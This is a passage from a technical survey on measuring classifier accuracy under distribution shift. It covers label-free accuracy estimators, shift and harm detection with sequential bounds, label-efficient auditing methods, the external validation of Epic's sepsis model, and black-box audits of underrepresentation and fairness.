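ATC is clearly the best of the three, but its error of 14 to 20 points on new subtypes makes it unusable there. For a hospital, the equivalent might be a form of the disease that no source patient had. Fitting a regression to known shifts doesn't solve the problem either. Garg and colleagues fitted one for the difference of confidences, using labelled shifts with the familiar subtypes of living things. This cut the method's error on new subtypes from 24 points to 13, but ATC's error was 10 without any fitting.

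They also analysed a simplified problem with one feature that always predicts the class and another that is only correlated with it. ATC's estimate is accurate if the only change is in how strongly the second feature correlates with the class. ATC can overestimate accuracy if the first feature covers a narrower range in the target data, so that the clearest cases are missing.

### Agreement-on-the-line

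Researchers had noticed that when they plotted many models' target accuracies against their source accuracies, the points often followed a straight line. This line can be used to predict a model's target accuracy, but fitting it directly requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks, plotted the same way, usually follows nearly the same line and can be measured without labels.

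The method works as follows:

1. Run at least three models on the reference set and on the unlabelled target cases.
2. For each pair of models, record how often they agree on each set.
3. Convert these rates with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which makes the relation straighter, and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
4. Apply the line to each model's source accuracy:

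$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b$$

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of reference patients and 83% of target patients, and another pair agrees on 80% and 71%. The line through these two points has $a = 0.91$ and $b = -0.21$, so a model with a source accuracy of 89% has an estimated target accuracy of 82%. A refined version, used in the table below, also accounts for how often that model agrees with the others on the target.

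| Shift | Agreement-on-the-line | ATC | Difference of confidences | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected photographs) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
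| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 6.8 |

Baek and colleagues state that the error is at most 2 points where agreement follows a line, but they report 3.9 points for CIFAR-10.2. ATC did very well on photographs but is off by 12 points on the tissue slides, the only medical example in the table.

Unlike the other methods, this one has a warning sign, a poorly fitting agreement line, which an auditor can check for without labels. On the tissue slides, models with similar source accuracy had very different target accuracy, so their accuracies did not fall on a line. The agreement line also fit poorly there, with an $R^2$ (1 for a perfect line) of 0.23. The $R^2$ was 0.42 for the wildlife cameras and at least 0.97 for the other four. An auditor who finds a poor fit should discard the estimate.

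A good fit is weaker evidence. In the smoking town, the records look the same as at the source, so every pair of models agrees exactly as often as before. The points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, and the method returns the source accuracy. Difference of confidences and ATC also return the source accuracy, and disagreement between runs stays at its source level, because the models' outputs have not changed.

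The method is also hard for outsiders to apply. A vendor can use saved versions from a single training run as the additional models, but a customer has to find other models for the same task, such as competing products. The calculation needs at least three models, and Baek and colleagues used at least 50 on each dataset. The agreement line did not match the accuracy line for decision trees and linear models, so the method is unsuitable for many classifiers of tabular patient records.

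Source and target accuracy can move in opposite directions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced this effect on handwritten digits and satellite images by combining wrong labels with a misleading feature, such as a colour that tends to accompany a digit. With many wrong labels, the networks that did better on the source did worse on the target. When training on the satellite images stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels, higher source accuracy again went with higher target accuracy. A buyer who compares products by source accuracy alone could pick one of the worst for its own patients.

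All the methods in the following table also need unlabelled target inputs.

| Method | From the model | Other requirements | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Probabilities | Nothing | The model is calibrated on the target |
| Difference of confidences | Probabilities | Reference set | Overconfidence is the same in both populations |
| ATC | Probabilities | Reference set | Mistakes above the threshold still balance correct predictions below it |
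| Disagreement | Decisions | A second training run | The runs as a group are calibrated on the target |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Decisions | Reference set; at least two other neural networks for the task | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line |

### Language models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the last method on pretrained models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, after further training on a specific task. Several runs from the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes on new data, so agreement falls less than accuracy and the estimate is too high. This probably explains why disagreement did so badly on the Amazon reviews, since that test also used a pretrained language model.

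The runs became different enough when each one started with a random last layer. The estimates were then off by an average of 6.3% of the true score when question-answering models moved from Wikipedia to Amazon reviews, and 11.7% when models judged sentence pairs from a new source. When the runs differed only in the order of the training data, the errors were 10.3% and 15.4%. Combining different pretrained models also worked on language tasks, and an auditor could do that with open models, given enough labelled data to train them. The models tested are old and small by current standards, and they do not include chat models that a customer can only prompt.

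Chat models may agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models' readings of texts with those of people. On its scale of excess agreement, pairs of 2024 models scored 0.056 and pairs of 2026 models 0.178. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so the newer models read more like people, but they remained much closer to each other. The newer models were also more often frontier models, and the paper can't separate the effect of being newer from that of being a frontier model. If models share mistakes in the same way on tasks with right answers, agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. The same problem affects the common practice of using one language model to grade another.

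*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested eight label-free measures of confidence on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, some based on the probability of the answer and others on the similarity between several answers to the same question. The probability of the most likely answer did best on short answers, but every measure was close to chance on long ones. A user may be able to choose a threshold on a near-chance score that gives the right error rate on the reference set, but has no reason to expect it to do so on new data.

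*Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) has more encouraging results for language models that label data. It uses a second model to check how consistent the labels are, and reports that the resulting consistency ratio correlates strongly with accuracy across ten text datasets and four models. The ratio could help a customer choose between models. But the customer would need labelled cases to convert it into an accuracy, and a model that makes the same mistake every time would still look consistent.

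### Choosing where to collect labels

An auditor who can't get enough labels for every site can use these estimates to decide where to label first. Suppose a vendor's classifier runs at ten hospitals, and ATC estimates an error of 9–12% at eight of them but over 20% at the other two. It makes sense to follow up patients at those two first. The auditor should still label a random sample at the other eight, because a hospital in the smoking town would be among those with low estimates.

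The estimates are not good enough to certify that a classifier is safe at a particular hospital. An average error of 2 points over many image datasets puts no limit on the error at one hospital, as the tissue slides show. An auditor with good reason to assume covariate or label shift can weight the reference records instead, and should state the assumption next to the result.

With labels from the target, the auditor can drop the assumption. True outcomes for 500 randomly chosen patients give the error rate with a standard error of about 1.5 to 1.7 points, which is precise enough to tell 13.0% from 18.1%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for prediction sets that must be reliable within each class. If any shift is possible, an auditor can measure how reliable the sets are with labelled target data,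 but not with only source labels and unlabelled target inputs. The number of labels needed per class grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving that error takes about four times as many labels.

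## Monitoring and measuring with few labels (from 2021)

An auditor can use outcomes from a few hundred randomly chosen patients to estimate a model's error rate, and the estimate is valid whatever kind of shift has occurred. But collecting outcomes costs money, and the population may change again after the audit. A hospital therefore needs a way to tell when to measure again, and to do so with as few labels as possible.

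### Tests for any change

A shift test checks whether recent data could plausibly have come from the source population. It requires unlabelled cases from both the source and the target. Rabanser and colleagues compared several such tests on small images with artificial shifts. Each test reduced every image to a few numbers, then compared the distributions of those numbers in the source and target data.

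The classifier itself can do the reduction. If it returns probabilities, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two distributions. Ten classes require ten tests, so a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/10. If the classifier returns only decisions, a chi-squared test compares how often it predicts each class. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

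| What the test compares | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Output of a model trained to tell source from target | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| The classifier's decisions | 22% | 46% | 57% |

An API customer who receives probabilities can therefore run the most sensitive of these tests. Label shift was among the hardest changes to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues removed images of one class, the test on probabilities detected the shift in 7% of runs with 200 images and 70% of runs with 10,000.

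Many alarms come from harmless shifts. In one experiment, the source and target photographs showed objects from opposite sides. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They even detected a shift between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently. In the hospital example, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 5% lowers the error, but a test at the 5% level with 1,000 patients from each population still raises an alarm somewhat more than half the time. The alarm also doesn't show whether the patients, the scanner or the vendor's model changed.

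Some changes are also expected. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) describe a skin-lesion classifier whose patients vary in age during the day. Any one hour's patients differ from the reference set, so a strict test would constantly raise alarms. They recommend letting the user name a context variable, here age, and raising an alarm only for differences that age doesn't explain.

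An alarm can be useful even if the classifier's error hardly changes. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, want to notice dengue outbreaks quickly, both to correct the classifier's scores and to warn public health officials. They assume label shift, which makes it possible to calculate from a calibrated score $p(x)$ how much more common a record is during an outbreak:

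$$\lambda(x) = \frac{q}{\pi}\,p(x) + \frac{1-q}{1-\pi}\,\big(1-p(x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the usual prevalence and $q$ the outbreak prevalence. One version of their detector starts at $R_0 = 1$, updates $R_t = \max(1, R_{t-1})\,\lambda(x_t)$ after every patient and raises an alarm when $R_t$ reaches a chosen level. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, a flagged patient multiplies $R$ by 1.82 and an unflagged one by 0.83. With an alarm level of 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 patients apart on average, and an outbreak triggers the alarm after roughly 100 patients. If the hospital doesn't know $q$, it can average over a range of values. A new scanner that causes more false positives would set off the same alarm.

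### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. A hospital that tests each month's new patients separately has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it instead tests all patients seen so far each month, successive results are similar, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still approaches 100% as the testing continues.

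In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) demonstrated this with simulated data whose true average was known. They calculated an ordinary lower bound that should exceed the true average (a false alarm) in no more than 10% of runs. The bound met this standard when they calculated it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

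Dividing a 10% false-alarm limit among all planned tests controls false alarms but ignores the overlap in the tests' data, so real changes take longer to detect. Cobb and Van Looveren found detectors whose actual false-alarm rate was orders of magnitude below the stated limit. Such detectors miss changes they could have caught at the limit the user chose.

A better solution is a bound that holds at every time simultaneously. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets that the classifier's error exceeds 11%. Each mistake multiplies the gambler's money by 1.89, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.89. If the error is exactly 11%, the average multiplier is $0.11 \times 1.89 + 0.89 \times 0.89 = 1$, so the game is fair. If the error is lower, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of *ever* reaching 20 euros is at most 1/20, however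 often the hospital looks. If the error is 20% from the start, the gambler reaches 20 euros after about 100 patients. Practical methods adjust the size of the bets as they go.

### Testing for harm as outcomes arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds to raise an alarm only when the error has risen by more than the hospital is willing to tolerate. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper bound $U_s$ on the source error from a reference set.
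2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound $L_t$ on the running error, meaning the expected error averaged over all target patients so far.
3. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U_s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated increase.

If $U_s$ fails with probability at most 2.5% and $L_t$ ever fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, even if the population keeps changing during the test.

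Uncertainty at the source adds to the tolerance. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 reference cases, $U_s$ was about 2.5 points above the measured error. With a measured error of 11% and a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm would require a lower bound above 18.5%. A larger reference set makes the test more sensitive without requiring new outcomes from the target.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 points. Only one of several distortions, moving the digits sideways or up and down, consistently did serious harm, although to a person it looks like the least harmful one. They also monitored prediction sets on photographs with artificial fog, where only the thickest fog consistently lowered coverage by more than 5 points.

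Because the running error is an average since monitoring began, a late change takes time to show. If the error is 11% for the first 5,000 patients and then jumps to 30%, the running error exceeds 16% only after about 1,800 more patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and reacting to the first alarm from any of them. If each test has a false-alarm probability of $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is then guaranteed to be at least $1/\delta$ steps. The common choice of $\delta = 5\%$ guarantees only 20 steps. A hospital that wants an average of at least 10,000 patients before a false alarm needs $\delta = 0.01\%$.

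The test needs a reference set, the model's decisions and target outcomes, which may arrive late. As with recalibration, the hospital must also follow up all unflagged patients or a random sample of them. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that even an accurate measure of error can produce unwanted alarms, for example when an image classifier predictably does worse at night.

### Predicting errors instead of observing them

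In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the outcomes with estimates from a second model, which they train on labelled source records to predict the first model's errors. These estimates can be quite inaccurate, as long as they are usually higher for cases with larger errors.

Amoukou and colleagues mark every case whose predicted error exceeds a threshold, because averaging the predicted errors would carry the predictor's inaccuracy into the test. They choose the threshold and the definition of a large error together, using source records outside the predictor's training data. Among the pairs for which at most 20% of marked cases have small errors, they choose the one that finds the largest share of the large errors.

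For the disease classifier, suppose the predictor marks 10% of source patients, made up of 8% whom the classifier gets wrong and 2% whom it gets right. In the target population, the predictor marks 20% of patients. Subtracting the 2% gives an estimate that the classifier is wrong about at least 18% of all target patients, apart from a margin for sampling error. This estimate can be compared with the full source error of 11%, but the test is more sensitive if it is compared with the 8% of source patients who were both marked and misclassified.

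The subtraction is valid only if marked patients whom the classifier gets right are no more common in the target than at the source. This assumption fails even if the classifier is right about only one in five marked patients, because those it gets right now make up 4% of all patients, and the true figure is then 16%. If the new patients only look unusual and the classifier handles them well, the alarm may be entirely false. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold exactly, but report only small violations in realistic settings.

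Their guarantee covers false alarms but not missed ones. In the smoking town, the test, like every other method that uses only unlabelled target data, raises no alarm as the error rises.

They simulated 7,273 shifts in four tabular datasets by leaving groups out of the training data and then reintroducing them. They called a shift harmful if the same test, run on the true errors, would have raised an alarm. The thresholded method detected 83% of harmful shifts and 11% of its alarms were false, compared with 67% and 41% for averaging the predicted errors. The comparison somewhat favours the thresholded method, because its definition counted 2,971 shifts as harmful and the other only 1,218, which left fewer shifts where an alarm would be false.

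A test on census data is closer to real use. It used income classifiers, each trained on 2014 data from one US state or Puerto Rico and then applied to other states and years. The thresholded method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms, while averaging detected 1%. An alarm from this method is a good reason to collect outcomes, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

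### How many labels a measurement needs

Suppose an auditor expects an error near 13% and wants to measure it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a random sample from a large population, the normal approximation gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.13 \times 0.87}{0.03^2} \approx 480$$

The approximation depends on the expected error and on the sample being large. Hoeffding's bound holds for any error rate and any sample size, but needs far more labels:

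$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.03^2} \approx 2{,}050$$

The difference arises because Hoeffding's bound allows for the most variable case, an error rate of 50%. Podkopaev and Ramdas used bounds that adapt to the observed variation. These keep the guarantee but are much tighter when errors are rare.

A sample that measures the overall error rate to within 3 points measures sensitivity less precisely. During the outbreak, 480 random patients include about 144 who are ill, which is enough to measure sensitivity only to within about 6.5 points.

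### Getting more from each label

The auditor can get by with fewer than 480 labels by using the models' outputs to identify where mistakes are likely. Suppose the classifier has low confidence for 20% of patients, with an error of 45%, and high confidence for the other 80%, with an error of 5%. The overall error is again 13%.

Stratified sampling draws separate random samples from the two groups and combines their error rates $\hat e_g$ according to each group's share $W_g$ of the population:

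$$\hat R = \sum_g W_g\,\hat e_g$$

If each group's share of the sample equals its share of the population, 370 labels are enough, because chance no longer affects how many doubtful patients the sample contains. Giving about 36% of the labels to doubtful patients, the more variable group, lowers this to 320. Splitting patients by the classifier's flag would help much less. In the outbreak, the error is 23% among flagged patients and 9% among the rest, so a proportional sample would still need about 465 labels.

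Active testing chooses which patients to label, one at a time. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use a second model, the surrogate, to predict each patient's label and, from that, the classifier's likely loss. They sample patients with a large expected loss more often. The surrogate can learn from each new label, which can improve later choices.

The sample then contains too many difficult patients, and its plain error rate is too high. If the auditor picks each doubtful patient three times as readily as each confident one, the expected error in the sample is 22%. Active testing corrects this with weights from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). With $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ patients, the estimate is

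$$\hat R = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1+(r_m-1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}, \qquad r_m = \frac{1/(N-m+1)}{q_m}$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th patient and $q_m$ the probability with which the auditor picked that patient from those remaining. The ratio $r_m$ compares the patient's chance in a purely random draw with $q_m$, so it is below 1 for patients whom the auditor favours. If all remaining patients were equally likely, the weight is 1. With 350 labels from 10,000 patients, the first one gets a weight of about 0.49 if doubtful and 1.39 if confident. The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is bad, provided every remaining patient has some chance of selection.

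The number of labels needed depends heavily on how one turns expected losses into sampling probabilities. Kossen and colleagues sample in proportion to the expected loss, which for counting mistakes is the predicted chance of a mistake. In the example, this needs 480 labels even with a perfect surrogate, exactly as many as random sampling, because patients the model is confident about are sampled so rarely that each mistake on them gets a very large weight. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the chance, which gives the ratio of three to one, needs about 350. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses this root-mean-square version and explains why it is the better approximation.

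A bad surrogate can make active testing worse than random sampling. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues saw this happen on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) points out that unsuitable weights from early rounds stay in the estimate even after the surrogate has improved. Its method drops the weights and averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool. This can work well with very few labels, but any error in the surrogate biases the result. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies the weighted method to language models, with a surrogate that learns from examples in its prompt.

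Prediction-powered inference starts from a second model's answers for every patient. Write $\tilde\ell_i$ for the classifier's loss if the second model's answer were the truth, so for counting mistakes it is 1 when the two models disagree. Its average over the whole pool, $\tilde R$, costs no labels. With $M$ random labels, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\ell_i - \lambda(\tilde\ell_i-\tilde R)\big)$$

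Suppose the models disagree on 15% of all patients but 17% of the labelled ones, and the classifier is wrong on 14% of the labelled ones. The sample seems to contain slightly too many difficult patients, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimated error rate drops from 14% to 12%. The second model's answers can be wrong without biasing the result, because the correction averages to zero over random samples.

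The saving depends on how well disagreement tracks real mistakes. Suppose that for 10% of all patients the classifier is wrong and the models disagree, and for another 3% it is wrong and the models agree. The auditor then needs 340 labels with $\lambda = 1$ and 270 with the best value, 0.63. If disagreement were unrelated to mistakes, the auditor would need about 1,030 labels with $\lambda = 1$.

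| Method | What the auditor needs besides labels | Labels for ±3 points in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing | 480 |
| Stratified sampling | The classifier's confidence | 370, or 320 with the best allocation |
| Active testing | A surrogate | 350 with square roots, 480 without |
| Prediction-powered inference | A second model for the same task | 340, or 270 with the best $\lambda$ |

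Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine the last two by applying active testing's weights to the corrected losses. This also changes the sampling probabilities, because patients whose loss the second model already explains need to be sampled less often. They tested the combination on four tabular datasets and the two image datasets, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. It was more accurate than random sampling and active testing except on Tiny-ImageNet, where $\lambda = 1$ did about as well as random sampling. The method that averages predicted losses was sometimes better when there were very few labels.

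They also derive confidence intervals, which an auditor needs to defend the result. In their experiments, these intervals were narrower than the alternatives and needed no more labels to reach the intended 90% coverage. The coverage guarantee holds only for large samples. An auditor can fix $\lambda$ at 0.5 as a cautious choice, or estimate it from the labels, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

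These methods require a list of target patients for the auditor to choose from and outcomes for the patients selected, but not the classifier's weights or training data. An outside auditor with only query access has neither the list nor the outcomes, though a hospital can provide them.

### Choosing a response under a label budget

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) automates the hospital's decision about what to do after an alarm. The system uses labels from a random sample of recent cases to calculate an upper bound on the current error. If the bound is below a limit, the system may continue and choose a low-effort action such as recalibration. Otherwise, it passes cases to people and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

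This approach lets the model run only while the data prove that it is safe, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's test lets it run until the data prove harm. Suppose the error limit is 20% and the measured error is 13%. With 100 labels, the one-sided Hoeffding upper bound is 25%, so the system would hand over cases even though the model is probably within the limit. Lowering the bound to 20% takes about 300 labels, or more if the bound has to hold at all times.

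The system chooses an action by estimating from monitoring signals whether the shift is covariate shift, concept shift or a change in one subgroup, then weighing each action's expected benefit against its cost. One label costs 0.05 units, recalibration 0.2, adaptation without labels 1, returning to an earlier version 1.5 and retraining 12. The table shows results for tissue slides from a changing sequence of hospitals, with a limit of 20%.

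| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Hand over uncertain cases | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Choose actions without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Choose actions with the error bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The bound appears worthwhile, since adding it removed all seven remaining violations. But a system can also avoid violations by handing over many cases, and the main results don't include the share handed over. The total cost would cover at most 492 labels if the system took no other actions, which is few for certifying a model repeatedly. The system learned to recognise kinds of shift from simulated examples, but unlabelled signals can't reliably distinguish these kinds in real data.

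A customer could use only part of the system, because adaptation and retraining require the model's weights and some of the monitoring signals require its features. The customer can still request labels, recalibrate scores and pass cases to doctors, and the error bound requires only decisions and outcomes.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of such a measurement is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The model produces a score that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health records, supplied it to hundreds of hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and didn't need the model's weights or training data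 to do so.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At the alert threshold studied, the score flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Of the flagged stays, 12% involved sepsis. The area under the curve, the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation.

Chance can't explain the low sensitivity, because the estimate from 2,552 cases has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A much smaller study would have been enough for a warning, since the hospital could have ruled out a sensitivity of 50% with 100 sepsis cases, from about 1,500 stays. The gap in the area under the curve is harder to interpret because it depends on how each side defines sepsis and its onset.

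In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model. The new version used a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Those orders are a poor input for an early warning because they often mean that a doctor already suspects an infection. Epic also recommended training the model on each hospital's own patients before use.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using about 77,000 Michigan hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and it fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. An evaluator therefore needs the time of each score and each treatment as well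 as the final diagnosis. The stays date from before the revision, so the study doesn't show whether the new version is better.

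## What queries alone reveal to an outside auditor (from 2022)

The University of Michigan could evaluate Epic's sepsis model because it had both the scores and the patients' outcomes. A journalist or regulator may only be able to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Since 2022, researchers have proposed ways to find out from such queries whether the developer trained the model on too few members of some group, and whether the model has changed. Most of these methods also need other resources, such as labelled data or a copy of a model.

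### Groups missing from the training data

A disease classifier may make more mistakes on old patients than on young ones because the vendor trained it on too few old patients, or because the disease is harder to recognise in them. More data would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) proposes a test for the first explanation.

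The audit is modeled as a game between a vendor and an auditor. A coin toss decides whether the vendor draws $n$ training records from the proper population, which the model should represent, or from one in which the groups have different shares. Within each group, records and outcomes have the same distribution in both populations. The vendor trains a model on the records, and the auditor queries it and guesses which population they came from. The auditor knows the proper population, the learning algorithm and $n$, but never sees the training records.

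The audit relies on overfitting. A model that overfits is more accurate on records close to those it was trained on, so a model trained mostly on young patients gains some accuracy on the young and loses some on the old. To measure this, the auditor uses the vendor's algorithm to train a comparison model on the proper population, then tries to distinguish the two models by their accuracy on each group.

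In a simplified version, the auditor receives an answer from one of the two models, chosen at random, and guesses "vendor" whenever the answer is right. If the vendor's model is right about a share $v_g$ of group $g$ and the comparison model about a share $c_g$, these guesses are correct with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(v_g - c_g)$$

Suppose the vendor's model is right for 94% of young patients and 80% of old ones, and the comparison model is right for 90% and 84%. The guesses are then correct 52% of the time for young patients and 48% for old ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 50%, no better than chance, so the auditor uses the 4-point gap between the groups as evidence of underrepresentation.

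Two models trained on different random samples also differ somewhat by chance. The full procedure accounts for this:

1. Train two models on separate samples from the proper population. One stands in for the vendor's model and the other is the comparison model.
2. Fit a logistic regression that guesses which of the two produced a batch of answers, using only the average accuracy on the batch. Record how much better it does on one group than on the other.
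3. Repeat with new samples to find how large this gap gets by chance, and set a threshold that chance exceeds only 10% of the time.
4. Put the vendor's model in the place of the stand-in and measure the gap again. A gap above the threshold suggests underrepresentation.

For groups completely absent from the training data, Juarez and colleagues report an area under the curve (AUC) of 80–100% for telling the resulting models from models trained on the proper population. They also tested milder underrepresentation with models that predict warfarin doses and incomes. The proper population was split evenly between the majority and minority groups, and the table shows the results as the majority's share of the training data approached 50%.

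| Majority's share of training data | AUC, warfarin | AUC, income | Detected, warfarin | Detected, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| 80% | 63% | 71% | 38% | 41% |
| 70% | 58% | 59% | 24% | 24% |
| 60% | 49% | 50% | 12% | 15% |

The detection rates are measured at a 10% false alarm rate, so the result in the last row is little better than guessing. The audit detects when a group is almost absent, but usually not when its share has fallen from 50% to 20%.

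It is less clear how much the audit improves on simply comparing the model's accuracy in the two groups. In a test on face photographs, the simple comparison's AUC was nearly 100% and the audit's was 80%. On the income data the simple comparison did far worse, with an AUC of 0% when the majority's share was 60%. That figure is hard to explain, because at that share the training data is close to the proper population, and any method of telling the two apart should score near 50%. The simple comparison may have been set up unfavourably.

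A positive result also needs care. Suppose an auditor tests 100 models, 10 of which had training data that was 90% majority. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the audit would flag 8 of these and 9 of the other 90, so fewer than half of the flagged models were trained on such data. Juarez and colleagues did not estimate how common underrepresentation is among commercial models. They also note that underrepresentation doesn't always cause unequal accuracy. When their warfarin training data was 80% White and 20% Asian, the model's error was about the same for both groups.

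The auditor needs only decisions from the vendor, but has to get other information and data elsewhere. The auditor must know the learning algorithm and its settings, which Juarez and colleagues suggest looking for in patents and technical documentation. They found that the audit can work even if the auditor doesn't know the size of the training set. The auditor also needs enough labelled records from the right population, marked by group, to train models repeatedly. The experiments used five separate sets of 600 patients for warfarin and five of 44,000 people for income. An auditor could hardly meet these requirements for a large language model.

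### Querying with the wrong population

Even an auditor who only wants to measure a model's behaviour has to choose which inputs to send. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, study what happens when these inputs come from a different population than the one the model serves. Their main example is demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction:

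$$\mu = \big|\,P(\text{flag} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{man})\,\big|$$

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of young patients and 40% of old ones, regardless of sex. If a hospital's male and female patients have the same age distribution, $\mu$ is zero. Now suppose an auditor tests the classifier on a group in which 50% of women but only 20% of men are old. It flags 25% of the women and 16% of the men. The auditor has measured the test group correctly, but the 9-point difference comes from that group's ages and doesn't apply to the hospital.

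Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the error can equal the distance $\alpha$ between the two populations, measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the populations assign to any set of records. Their proof constructs an extreme case. In the hospital example, a share $\alpha$ of the auditor's test records would have a mark that none of the hospital's patients have. The model flags every marked woman, no marked man, and half of the unmarked patients of each sex. At the hospital, it therefore flags women and men at the same rate. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the auditor finds that it flags 55% of women and 45% of men, a difference of exactly 10 points.

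The theorem gives an example, not an upper limit. If one group makes up 20% of each population and the two populations differ only within that group, a distance of 10% between them can change the group's rate of positive predictions by 50 percentage points.

They then tested a less contrived case with census data. They trained a model on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000, then measured the difference between men and women using the population of every other state in turn. The true value in California was 0.01, but the estimates were off by 0.13 on average. An auditor using data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have called the model unfair. The paper treats a difference of up to 0.2 as acceptable, based on the rule that one group's rate should be at least 80% of the other's. That conversion is loose, because rates of 50% and 35% differ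 by only 0.15 but fail the 80% rule.

An auditor who knows how the populations differ could reweight the test records, but vendors often keep this information confidential. P2NIA is a scheme for getting data from the vendor without exposing individual customers:

1. The auditor tells the vendor which groups to compare and how many records to send.
2. The vendor runs the model on its own customers' records and adds the predictions to them.
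3. The vendor either adds random noise to these records or trains a generator that produces artificial records with similar statistics.
4. The auditor calculates the fairness measure from the records received and sends no queries to the model.

The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect what the auditor sees. A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and smaller values protect people better. For a field with two possible values, the vendor keeps the true value with probability

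$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

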